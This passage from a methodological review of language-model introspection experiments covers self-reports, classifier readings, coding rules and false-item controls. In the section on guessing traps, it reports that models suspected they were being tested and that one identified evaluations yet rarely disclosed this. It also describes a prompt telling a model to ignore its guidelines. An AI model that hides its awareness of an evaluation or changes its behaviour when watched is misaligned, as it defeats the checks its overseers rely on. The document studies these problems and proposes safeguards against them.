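The experimenter trains the classifier, so a correct guess shows that the network contains some information, not that the model reported it.

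Ratings can depend on the internal state. When Martorell and Bianchi steered models along directions such as happy to sad, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. Averaged over models, it moved by 0.9 to 2.1 points on a 0–9 scale. But asking a question also changes the state, and a model that has just said no may give a low number to match, so it is safer to collect the spoken answer and the rating in separate conversations.

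Suppose an experimenter gives 50 true and 50 false descriptions to two more copies of the flat-choosing model, and asks for a yes or no in one conversation and a rating from 0 to 10 in another:

| Hypothetical copy | True items accepted | False items accepted | Average rating, true items | Average rating, false items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denier | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Constant rater | 40 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

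The denier answers no to every item, true or false, so its spoken answers don't distinguish the two. Its ratings do, if the difference is consistent across items. It may answer no to any item it would rate below 5. The constant rater's spoken answers separate true items from false ones well, but its ratings are useless, perhaps because it rates everything 7.

### A constant answer with varying confidence

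*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* compared eight models, one of which, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved like the denier. It denied any change on all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials with a readable answer. However, its average confidence in that answer was lower on the altered trials (0.620) than on the shams (0.858). Treating lower confidence as a sign of alteration gave an AUROC of 0.647.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ferrara checked the confidence of eight models, and this was the largest result, with no correction for selecting it. The 95% interval, from 0.57 to 0.72, assumes that the 190 answers are independent, but they came from only 24 test questions. The next best model, GLM-4-9B, had an AUROC of 0.571, with an interval that barely excludes chance.

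A model can also lose confidence without detecting that it has been altered. If the alteration makes Qwen less sure of every answer, Qwen will also be less sure that the Earth isn't flat. An experimenter could test this by applying the same alteration and asking how confident Qwen is in its answers to such questions.

### A yes in the middle layers and a no at the end

*Latent Introspection* mainly tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and stopped the injection before the question. When the model was given an accurate description of the injection and no further information, its average probability of answering yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so its spoken answer would nearly always be no in either case.

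The researchers then used the logit lens, which turns an intermediate layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the 64-layer model, a difference between injected and unaltered runs emerged at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62. Under injection, the probability of a yes approached 100% in those peak layers, then fell sharply over the last two or three layers.

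Background information made the model's answer reflect some of this difference. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier activations, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of a yes under injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, it rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Filler text of the same length, an upbeat text about gardening, and a history of human introspection all helped much less. The effect doesn't hold for every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

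The study also contains something close to a false item. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the model, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. The literal answer is no, but the scoring counted yes as correct under injection. With the background document, the model's accuracy was 84% on this version and 70% on the version that described the injection accurately. An accuracy of 84% requires an average probability of at least 68% for yes under injection. The model therefore accepted the false account more readily than the true one, which suggests that it could tell that something had been done but not what.

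*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* applies the logit lens to trials on which Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its value on unaltered trials, and it dropped in the late layers. An appendix gives the increase as a million times or more. Even a thousandfold increase can leave the spoken answer unchanged, because a "no" that starts out 100,000 times as likely as "yes" is still 100 times as likely afterwards.

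Lederman and Mahowald took the same reading on false questions such as "Do most spiders have six legs?" At most layers, injection left the ratio at or below its usual value, so a general push towards yes doesn't explain the rise on the real question. But these were plain questions, and Qwen had accepted false claims far more often when the question copied the form of the experiment. Reading the middle layers during the question about hands would be a harder test.

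### Two accurate channels that do not match

A disagreement between a model's score and its spoken answer does not necessarily mean that the model is withholding anything. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model treats as grammatical. The sentences in each pair differed in one feature, as in "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". In the direct method, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. In the other, they asked the model a question, such as which is the better English sentence, and measured the probabilities of the possible replies.

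All 21 open models did better than chance by both methods, and most were accurate. But the two methods agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Larger models did better when asked, and smaller ones on the direct comparison.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. After accounting for how similar the models were, they found no such advantage. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. The models seem to answer questions about grammar using learned information about grammar, without using the probabilities that generate their text. An experimenter who treats the probabilities as the model's true judgment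 and the answer as a faulty report of it may be comparing two separate abilities. The study used no special training, so it doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models showed an advantage in predicting themselves only after training.

### Checking a denial with a classifier

Some researchers use classifiers to test whether a model believes what it says. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, did this with Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They asked each model 51 general questions about itself, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", then asked the same questions about language models in general and about humans. They also added a negated version of each question. Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself.

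They then trained classifiers to read from the activations which answer the model took to be true, regardless of the answer it was about to give. The training questions had known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. On some runs, they instructed the model to answer every question yes or every question no, so that some of its answers would contradict what it knew. The training set also included knowledge that models are likely to deny having, such as how to assemble firearms. The most accurate classifier, a logistic regression, gave an average probability of 0.07 that Qwen took the claims about its own sentience to be true, which agrees with Qwen's denials.

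This agreement is informative because the classifier's scores had differed from Qwen's spoken answers in other cases. On new questions about fraud and cybersecurity, Qwen denied knowledge that it very likely has, while the classifier gave "yes" a probability close to one. When the prompt forced Qwen to say yes to every question, the classifier still gave "yes" a probability below 0.25 on whether Qwen is sentient.

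Two other classifiers failed these checks. Under the forced yes, the score from one of them rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, so it was largely tracking the spoken answer. Both also leaned towards no on negated questions such as "Is it true that you are not conscious?" On several questions they leaned towards no on the positive version as well, so the classifiers had a response bias of their own, and their lean on the negated questions is not good evidence of a hidden belief in being conscious.

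Even the better classifier could be wrong along with the model. Kaiser and Enderby asked 49 questions about hearing, touch and other senses that the models lack. When the questions were about the model itself, GPT-OSS-20B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.56, and the classifier gave 0.63. When they were about language models in general, the model gave 0.04. The model's written reasoning suggests that it often took "you" to mean the user, so its answers and the classifier's scores may agree because both reflect the same misreading.

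With a prompt similar to the one used by Berg and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B's average probability of answering yes about its own sentience rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the classifier's score barely moved, from 0.20 to 0.22. This apparent disagreement is hard to interpret because both measures fell on the questions about humans, the model's from 0.96 to 0.62 and the classifier's from 0.98 to 0.54. The prompt seems to have made the model less sure of its answers about both itself and humans, and it made the classifier unreliable on questions where yes was correct.

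Kaiser and Enderby find no clear evidence that the denials are untruthful. They add that a model can be truthful and still mistaken about itself.

### How coding creates or hides a disagreement

The experimenter has to turn replies into data, and the result can depend on how.

#### Unreadable replies

Ferrara's main analysis in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* dropped any pair of trials in which either reply was unreadable. Counting unreadable replies as "no change detected" instead moved the pooled d′ from +0.0039 to -0.1217. The score fell because altered trials had more unreadable replies than shams, so more of their replies were counted as "no". In another set of trials, for which Ferrara broke down the failures, 14.4% of replies were unreadable on altered trials and 11.1% on shams.

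Suppose a model says yes in 90% of its readable replies on both altered and sham trials, and 14 of 100 altered replies and 11 of 100 sham replies are unreadable. Dropping the unreadable replies gives a d′ of 0. Counting them as noes gives yes rates of 77% and 80% and a d′ of -0.09, although the model's readable answers did not discriminate between the two kinds of trial. The error can also be positive. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, produced so few readable replies that counting the rest as noes gave it a d′ of 0.83, nearly all of it because the share of unreadable replies differed between altered and sham trials.

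Qwen2.5-7B's confidence result hardly changed under the second coding (0.653 instead of 0.647), partly because few of its replies were unreadable.

#### Incoherent replies

Strong injections often produce nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates only from coherent replies, and they kept injection strengths at which at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer. Excluding nonsense is reasonable, since it is neither a yes nor a no, but this can leave very few replies. If 5 of 100 replies are coherent and 2 of those claim detection, the rate is 40% of coherent replies and 2% of all replies. Readers need both figures, and the experimenter should apply the same coherence rule to the false questions.

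Dropping replies that have no usable category can also remove most of the interesting data. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, these made up about 39% of replies in the tests where Ferrara kept an injection active during the question and in their controls. Ferrara had another model label them. Excluding them would have limited the analysis largely to the replies that the injection had disturbed least.

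#### Lenient judges

Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku to grade replies. The instructions named the injected word and asked the grader to be very lenient, so that "weather" counted as correct for "lightning". They found the grader sometimes too permissive, and in a later experiment they searched for the word itself instead. A lenient judge can create a disagreement by making the free text seem to show recognition when a multiple-choice answer does not. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* used a judge from a different model family, which saw only the statement when grading the models' free descriptions of themselves.

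#### Hedged replies

A reply such as "I might be detecting something" is neither a yes nor a no. Suppose a model gives these replies:

| Hypothetical replies | Yes | Hedged | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 injection trials | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 sham trials | 0 | 5 | 95 |

If hedges count as noes, the hit rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 0%. If they count as yeses, the rates are 40% and 5%. If the experimenter drops them, the rates are 14% and 0%. It is better to keep the three categories in order (no, hedge, yes) and calculate the AUROC, which is 0.68 here, because this uses the information in the hedges without counting them as yeses.

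### Suppressed knowledge, or a signal that is not a report

Even when the coding is sound, the model may answer no while the score shows a clear signal. One reading is that the model has the knowledge, but something keeps it out of the answer. The other is that the injection leaves a trace that the experimenter can measure but the model never uses to answer the question.

*Latent Introspection* and Lederman and Mahowald's readings give the best support for suppression. The signal is a preference for "yes" that appears when the model is about to answer and fades just before the output. In *Latent Introspection*, adding a document to the prompt brought it out without any training. The default "no" that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced inside Gemma3-27B would explain the fading. *Latent Introspection* also suggests that the signal may fade because claims of introspection are rare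 in ordinary text, or because the model falls back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar. The paper tested none of these explanations. The injected concept can also often be identified from the middle layers, but the paper accepts Lederman and Mahowald's objection that this shows a lasting effect of the injection, not recognition.

When only a classifier detects an injection, the case is stronger that the injection left a mere trace in the network, rather than knowledge the model is suppressing. Rubin and colleagues located injections even in untrained networks, which had no knowledge to suppress. After such a network had processed 256 more tokens, a classifier still picked the altered sentence 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% when they had injected nothing. The gap between the classifier and the model's answer also depends on where the injection is made. The trained model's accuracy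 fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the injection moved from the first layer to layer 6 at the same relative strength.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* comes closest to testing the two readings against each other. Ferrara injected a "pain" vector into three models and recorded their forced choices, the probabilities of each option, free descriptions and completions of "Right now I feel". Apart from isolated small excesses, the models named pain no more often than their preceding text would explain. Yet a classifier distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The vector also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector and 16% to 29% under the sadness vector.

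Ferrara tested whether a trained denial of feelings was hiding this state by using an add-on to remove that denial from versions of Qwen. Qwen2.5-7B's answers shifted towards "a non-emotional push" in every condition, including the shams, and it still did not name pain. Ferrara also trained models to report the injected states, and they did so perfectly on new tasks. But for states not included in the training, they mostly answered "nothing" or named a similar state from the training. The training seems to have linked particular vectors to particular words, rather than unlocking a general ability to report.

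"Pain" may be the wrong word for the vector. When it was applied, models often completed sentences ending in "I feel:" with words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and never with a word for physical pain. A model that declines to call this state pain may therefore not be making a mistake.

The suppression reading is therefore plausible for injected concepts in some large models, but poorly supported for the pain vector. We can't tell which of the two readings explains Qwen2.5-7B's confidence result until someone repeats the experiment with false questions under the same alteration.

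### Naming the primary channel in advance

If an experimenter reads six independent channels, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. Before the test, the experimenter should therefore name a primary channel and set rules for unreadable, incoherent and hedged replies, then use that channel to decide whether the claim passes.

For a recognition claim, the spoken answer is the natural primary channel, because the claim is that the system accepts a description. If a pilot shows that the system answers no to every item, the experimenter can make the rating or a forced choice primary instead, but must then test it on new items. A classifier can't be the primary channel for this claim, because its output is not the system's own acceptance or rejection of the description.

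An experimenter can cite another channel in support only after it has passed the same false items as the primary one. For instance, the denier's ratings should be higher for "You prefer flats with more floor space" only in a copy that does prefer them. In an injection experiment, the experimenter needs to measure confidence, answer probabilities and classifier outputs both on sham trials and on false questions asked under the same injection. Lederman and Mahowald's probability readings have met part of this requirement, and Ferrara's confidence result has so far passed only the sham comparison.

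*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* has a useful rule for mixed results, which is to report the lowest level of claim whose conditions the data fully meet. For Qwen2.5-7B, that claim is that its confidence was lower on altered trials than on shams. If the spoken answer had been the primary channel for Hedberg's Qwen3-235B, "FALSE" would have counted as a rejection, and the higher scores would have been a reason to run another experiment.

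## How a system or an experimenter can pass the controls without recognition

False items are informative only if a system without self-knowledge would tend to accept them. A habit learned in training can lead such a system to reject false items, and an experimenter's choice of items, settings or exclusions can make it look as if it has self-knowledge. Experimenters can check for signs of most of these problems.

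### Denial as a policy

A learned habit of denying inner states can make a model reject every item, and the habit's strength depends on the model and the question. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then took a survey about what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the opening answers and gave denials in 18.0% of the surveys. For 84 of the models, the denial rate was at or below 25% both times, but the rate for Kimi-K2.5 rose from 2.5% to 100%. DeTure argues that companies have trained these models to misrepresent themselves, but nobody knows which answers to such a survey are true, so the percentages measure how often models gave denials, not how often the denials were false.

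Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the source of the habit in OLMo 2, a small open model. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus similar to OLMo 2's pretraining data. In the example dialogues its developers used for fine-tuning, the phrase occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

The finished model, with 1 billion parameters, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When Šekrst asked for a one-word answer without hedging, it gave 15 denials and 9 assertions. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of its 25 answers were that it was conscious. Most of the trained self-description also disappeared when she left out the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Šekrst concludes that the trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations would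 be.

A system with a denial policy answers according to a description's topic or phrasing, regardless of whether the description is true. The experimenter can detect this by writing true items in the vocabulary that triggers denials. In the flat-choosing experiment, copy A should accept "You have a preference for bright flats", but a copy with a denial policy may reject it because it mentions having a preference. The experimenter can then try "You usually choose the brighter flat". If the copy accepts this version and rejects its reversal, the earlier denial was hiding accurate information.

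### Rejecting whatever sounds exaggerated

If the true descriptions are modest and the false ones dramatic, a model can sort them by tone. A model that does this will also accept dull false statements and reject dramatic true ones, such as "You do billions of multiplications for every word you write", which is true of most large models.

The remedy is to make half of the strong claims true and half of the mild ones false. Copy A's weights on rent and size are -80 and -30, so "Rent matters far more to you than size" is strong and true, while "Size matters slightly more to you than rent" is mild and false. For copy B, whose weights are +35 and +85, the strong claim is false.

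### Having seen the test before

Lindsey's prompt and results are public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. That training could teach the model that a good subject answers no on shams, which would lower the false-alarm rate without any detection. It would not reveal whether a particular trial contains an injection. Exposure to the published list of 50 words would also help with naming, since a random guess from the list is right 2% of the time.

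Šekrst's results suggest that curated dialogues affect a model's self-description more than text about chatbots does. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 had been trained on plenty of text about chatbots, but it described itself as an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations of plain questions. Fine-tuning on a small set of curated dialogues made such descriptions the default. By analogy, a few hundred example dialogues that resemble a self-report test may affect a model more than a paper about the test would.

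A model that was trained on the items will do better on them than on new items of the same kind, so the experimenter should include both. Items based on newly drawn random weights can't have been in the original model's training text.

### Guessing which items are traps

Recent frontier models often suspect they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated for the evaluation, and found similar results in other companies' models. A model that suspects a test may consider what an item is for. The item "You ask the furniture which flat to choose" has no obvious purpose except to catch careless answers, so the model can reject it on those grounds alone. Sham trials are safer because their text is the same as in injection trials.

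The experimenter can't rely on the model to disclose that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A better check is to give outside observers the full list and ask which items look like controls, rather than which are false. If they can pick out the false items this way, so can the model. The experimenter can then add true items that look just as pointless, such as "You read the listing before you choose the flat". The experimenter can also run the test with and without a warning about false items, to see whether the warning changes discrimination or only response bias.

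### Models trained to report injections

Researchers can also train a model to pass the controls. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 500 concepts. Half of the training examples contained an injected concept that the model had to name. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained either a random vector or no injection, and in both cases the model learned to answer that it detected nothing.

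After training, the models were tested on 121 new concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model reported an injection when there was none.

That record has limits. An evaluation included 125 trials without an injection, which puts the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 2.4% if the trials were independent. They probably were not, because the main test used only one question, the most common one in training. In a separate comparison of injection positions, Gemma 2 9B gave false alarms on 4% to 6% of trials without an injection. When the researchers trained and tested it with injections a quarter of the way through the network, it gave a false alarm on every one of those trials.

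The other controls were less independent of the training than they appear. Gemma correctly rejected 94% of random vectors and resisted 89% of prompts that named the wrong concept, but the training had included both kinds of trial. Gemma did worse on a newer kind, in which a system message made one concept the topic and the researchers injected another. It was right 70% of the time. Its errors were missed detections, and it did not name the concept from the message.

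#### Recognition or a learned alarm

In the most revealing test, Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors built in other ways and scaled to the usual size. Gemma detected 91% of those built with logistic regression, but only 1% of those built with principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction of greatest variation. Detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched the training vectors (r > 0.9). The researchers conclude that the model had learned to detect particular directions, not anomalies in general.

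A model trained to report certain vectors added to its activations recognises them in a narrow sense, because the state causes the report. But it recognises at most that a vector resembles those it was trained on. It does not recognise that someone altered its activations, since random vectors also alter them and the model usually answers no to those, as it was trained to. A detector for one family of directions would give the same results.

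The internal evidence is also consistent with an alarm that responds to different injections in a similar way. After training, the network gradually turned different injected vectors towards a shared direction. For "anger", the resulting change strongly favoured "Yes" over "No". This gives the right answer to the detection question, but if the change also occurs on other questions, the model will say yes to those too.

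The trained models also did not use the information to resist vectors that pushed them towards a wrong answer. These vectors succeeded more often after training in all five models tested, with their success rate in Gemma rising from 14.1% to 39.6% of trials. Singh and colleagues would count using such information for other purposes as evidence that a model represents its own state. The lack of resistance here is only weak evidence that the models do not, because the training did not reward resistance. The training also damaged other abilities, lowering Gemma's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

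New kinds of trial could help separate the two explanations. In this table, the alarm is one that responds to the trained directions and promotes "yes":

| New trial for a trained detector | Correct answer | Likely answer from an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Concept injected: "Do you have hands you can feel right now?" | No | Yes |
| Concept injected: "Is your processing free of injected thoughts?" | No | Yes |
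| Concept injected over the last sentence: "Was the injection in the first sentence?" | No | Yes |
| Nothing injected, but a long passage makes the model dwell on a concept: "Did someone inject a thought into your activations?" | No | Yes, if the passage produces the same direction |
| Random vector injected: "Did someone alter your activations?" | Yes | No |

These trials work only if the model has not trained on them. A developer could add all five to the next training set, and passing them would then be as weak a sign of recognition as rejecting random vectors is now.

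The trained vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* needs the same tests. Half of its 8,000 training examples contained an injection and half did not, so the training never included a false question under injection. The vector helped even when the concept was injected at a later layer than the vector. The researchers think the vector strengthens an existing ability and also makes the model report more assertively. False questions would show how much of the gain comes from this assertiveness.

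### Controls for a trained sense of internal states

Injections are unusual events, whereas Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report ordinary facts about their own processing, an ability he compares to a person's sense of where their limbs are. The main example uses models that send each token to a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. The model has to name the expert that a given layer ranked highest for a word such as "cat". The experimenter can read the correct answer from the computation, so any other answer is an error.

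A model could often name the right expert by learning which expert usually handles which word. Geiping therefore compared the model with a lookup table that gives the most frequent answer for each token and layer. With 32 experts, guessing is right 3.1% of the time and the table 19.0%. The trained model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, was right 70.5% of the time in conversation, and 62.5% of the time on the questions that the table got wrong. On another question, about the probability of the next word as read from a middle layer, a trained model scored higher, at 78.1%, but the table scored 76.5%.

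Geiping also used answers that had been true at an earlier stage of training. Training changes which experts a model uses, so some of the correct answers change too. On those questions, the model mostly gave the current answer rather than the old one, which is good evidence that it was not reciting a stored fact about an earlier version of itself.

A harder control kept the text identical. Processing a request in a batch instead of alone causes tiny rounding differences, which can change the top expert. In these cases, the model usually named one of the two candidates but could only guess which one was active. A model that estimated its routing from the text would do the same. However, the rounding differences may be too small for the model to detect. When Geiping forced the model to use different experts, some versions still answered better than chance, but they failed when he replaced the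 top expert with a random one.

The training had side effects that only false items could reveal. The original model never reported an injection. After conversational training on questions about its next-word predictions, it reported one on 20.6% of injection trials and 34.9% of sham trials, so these reports don't suggest that one kind of self-knowledge had led to another. After training on expert questions, the model's success rate at rejecting ill-posed questions fell from 83.7% to 65.1%. These percentages appear to come from a set of only 43 questions, so the fall is uncertain, but practice at giving definite answers could plausibly weaken a model's ability to say that a question has none.

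### Choices that favour the experimenter

#### Counting absurd items as evidence

Geiping added control questions like "do you have a toothbrush" to an existing set of questions about models' beliefs. After training, the answers to these control questions changed most, with the models claiming fewer human attributes. An experimenter who used such questions as the false items would have concluded that self-knowledge had improved. But the models' scores on a test of predicting their own behaviour stayed between 38.4% and 44.5%, compared with 41.3% before training.

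If most of the correct rejections come from the easiest kind of item, that is a sign of this problem, so experimenters should report the acceptance rate for each kind separately.

#### Dropping inconvenient items

Some false items, like the leprechaun item, turn out to be true or ambiguous and should be removed. But an experimenter may look for flaws only in the items that hurt the result. Suppose a model accepts 15 of 50 true descriptions and 10 of 50 false ones, for a d′ of 0.32. The experimenter rereads the 10 false descriptions it accepted, decides that 5 were ambiguous and removes them. The model has now accepted 5 of 45 false descriptions, which raises its d′ to 0.70.

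If nearly all the items excluded from a published result are false items that the model accepted, that is a sign that the experimenter chose the exclusions after seeing the answers. To prevent this, someone who has not seen the answers should review every item, true and false, under a written rule. The experimenter should also report the score with nothing excluded.

#### Choosing the setting afterwards

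In an injection experiment, the experimenter can try many layers, strengths and prompts. Suppose a model detects nothing and answers yes on 10% of trials at every setting and on 10% of shams. If the experimenter tries 20 settings with 50 trials each, the setting with the highest rate will show about 18.5% on average. The sham rate stays near 10%, because a sham has no layer or strength to choose. The difference of more than 8 points comes entirely from selecting the highest of the 20 rates.

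*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used the layer and strength with the highest success rate in Gemma3-27B. This is reasonable in a study of how detection works, and choosing the best setting probably inflates the success rate only slightly with 500 concepts. A claim about how often a model succeeds needs test concepts that were not used to choose the setting, like those of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. Lederman and Mahowald's results differ sharply between layers, which is a reason to publish the results for every setting as well.

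### A prediction that failed

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) is a small study that specified in advance what result would count against its prediction, and then got that result. Two Claude models estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal, after reading a misleading figure. They also listed anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate, before or after giving it. The study predicted that they would mention the misleading figure more often if they made the list first. Equal rates, or a higher rate when the list came second, would count as a failure. The test used only cases where the figure had moved a model's typical answer by at least 15%.

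There were 8 such cases among the 60 combinations of model and question, and the models mentioned the figure every time in both orders. The prediction therefore failed under the study's rule. But rates of 100% in both orders could hide an effect of timing, so the result is weak evidence about whether timing matters. A better registration would have specified how to handle that case.

The models also mentioned the figure in 98% to 100% of trials in the other 52 cases, where it had not moved the answer. These apparent false alarms were correct answers because of a flaw in the question's wording, which one of four AI agents acting as reviewers pointed out. The question asked what *could* bias the estimate, and a misleading figure could do so even if it had no effect this time, so the supposed false items were true.

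In a new version of the study, registered afterward, the models had to say what had actually changed the estimate. The rate fell from nearly 100% to 8.9% when the list came first and 5.0% when it came second. With the list first, the models mentioned the figure in 29.2% of trials for the 8 cases where it had mattered and 5.8% for the other 52, which suggests some self-knowledge.

This second finding is fragile. In 7 of the 8 cases, the model's typical answer was exactly the misleading figure, so it may have been accepting a source rather than drifting towards a number. The result also depends on the scoring rule. In a sample of 60 replies rescored more leniently, to count any mention of possible influence, the models mentioned the figure less often in the cases where it mattered (63% against 79%). A later analysis of individual trials found a stronger contrast, with mentions in 10 of the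 24 trials where the estimate had shifted and 15 of the 336 where it had not. But a reviewer suggested that analysis after the data were in, and repeated trials on the same question are not independent. The most secure result is the large effect of changing "could" to "actually changed".

### Safeguards, in order

Before any training or prompt-tuning, the experimenter should hold out whole kinds of false item, not just some items of each kind. Fonseca Rivera and Africa held out concepts, which showed their models could handle new words. Holding out random vectors as well would have shown whether the models could reject a kind of disturbance they hadn't been trained to reject.

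Each run needs fresh items. The easiest way to make them is with a program that draws new weights, concepts and sentences in fixed proportions, so that results from different runs remain comparable. Repeating a few old items alongside the new ones lets the experimenter keep checking whether items have leaked into training data.

Every claim should also appear with its wording reversed, as in the four versions of the sentence about daylight. An injection experiment needs reversed questions about the injection, and it also needs unrelated questions, some with the correct answer yes and some no.

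The next safeguard is a registered analysis, a dated plan published before the test. The plan should include the items or the program that makes them, the number of trials, the primary channel, the rules for excluding items and choosing settings, and the result that would refute the claim. It should also say what happens if the scores reach 0% or 100%. Šekrst adjusted her forty test items in a pilot, then froze them and kept even those that gave unexpected results. If a flaw in the wording appears later, the experimenter can report the original result and register a new test.

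Finally, the experimenter should publish every false item, with how many times each system was shown it and how many times the system accepted it. An average acceptance rate of 10% over 50 items could mean that the system accepts each item one time in ten, or that it always accepts five of them and never the rest. Readers need the wording of those five to judge whether they are badly written or show what the system gets wrong about itself.
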